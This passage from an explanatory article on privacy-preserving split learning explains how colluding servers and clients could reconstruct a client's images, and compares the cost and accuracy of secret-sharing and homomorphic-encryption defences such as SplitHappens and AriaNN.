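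Khan and colleagues' guarantee holds if an attacker controls at most one server and both servers follow the protocol. If the two servers collude, they can add their functions to get 3p + 6 and work out that the mask was 8, so the client's output was 7. They then have the same v as the server in an ordinary split network, but they still need a way to invert it. If a client joins them, it can provide a copy of f1 and matched pairs for a decoder.

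A single server colluding with a client is in a much weaker position. The colluding client knows how to turn v into an image but does not know the victim's mask, so the pair never obtains v. Khan and colleagues consider only one client, but the same reasoning should hold for several if each generates its own masks and keys. In PrivDFS, the same pair could train a decoder on one share and recover at least part of the image.

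This stronger guarantee is expensive. Khan and colleagues compared their system, SplitHappens, with ordinary split learning and with AriaNN, an earlier system that protects the whole network through function secret sharing. These are the results for the smaller of their two networks, after ten passes through the data:

| Method | MNIST training time | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR training time | CIFAR accuracy |
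|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary U-shaped split learning | 1.4 minutes | 99.30% | 1.2 minutes | 65.79% |
| SplitHappens | 171 minutes | 97.21% | 570 minutes | 45.78% |
| AriaNN | 1,191 minutes | 97.01% | 2,234 minutes | 65.57% |

SplitHappens runs the first layers without protection, which made it about seven times as fast as AriaNN on MNIST, but it still took more than 100 times as long as ordinary split learning. On CIFAR it lost 20 percentage points of accuracy. Khan and colleagues attribute such losses to more complex data, but AriaNN kept nearly all of its accuracy on the same dataset, so secret sharing alone cannot be the cause.

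Homomorphic encryption removes the need for a second server. The client encrypts v with its own key, the server computes on the encrypted values, and only the client can decrypt the result. Even if every server colluded with a client that supplied its copy of f1, they could not invert the victim's v because they could not decrypt it without the victim's key.

The main obstacle is again the amount of computation required. Common forms of homomorphic encryption support only addition and multiplication, so activation functions need approximations or further exchanges between the parties. Khan and colleagues note that one earlier system for encrypted split learning ran only one layer on the server.

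The *Ensembler* paper gives an idea of how much cryptographic protection slows a network that is only making predictions. Classifying 128 images with ResNet-18 took 3.94 seconds in an ordinary split network and 4.13 seconds with Ensembler. STAMP, a cryptographic system that also uses trusted hardware, took 309.7 seconds, about 79 times as long as the ordinary split network. The STAMP time comes from STAMP's own paper and was not measured on the same equipment, so this ratio is only approximate.

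The protection encryption gives also depends on who holds the keys. If several hospitals shared one decryption key to simplify their system, Hospital A could decrypt what Hospital B sent and use its own copy of the client model to reconstruct Hospital B's scan.
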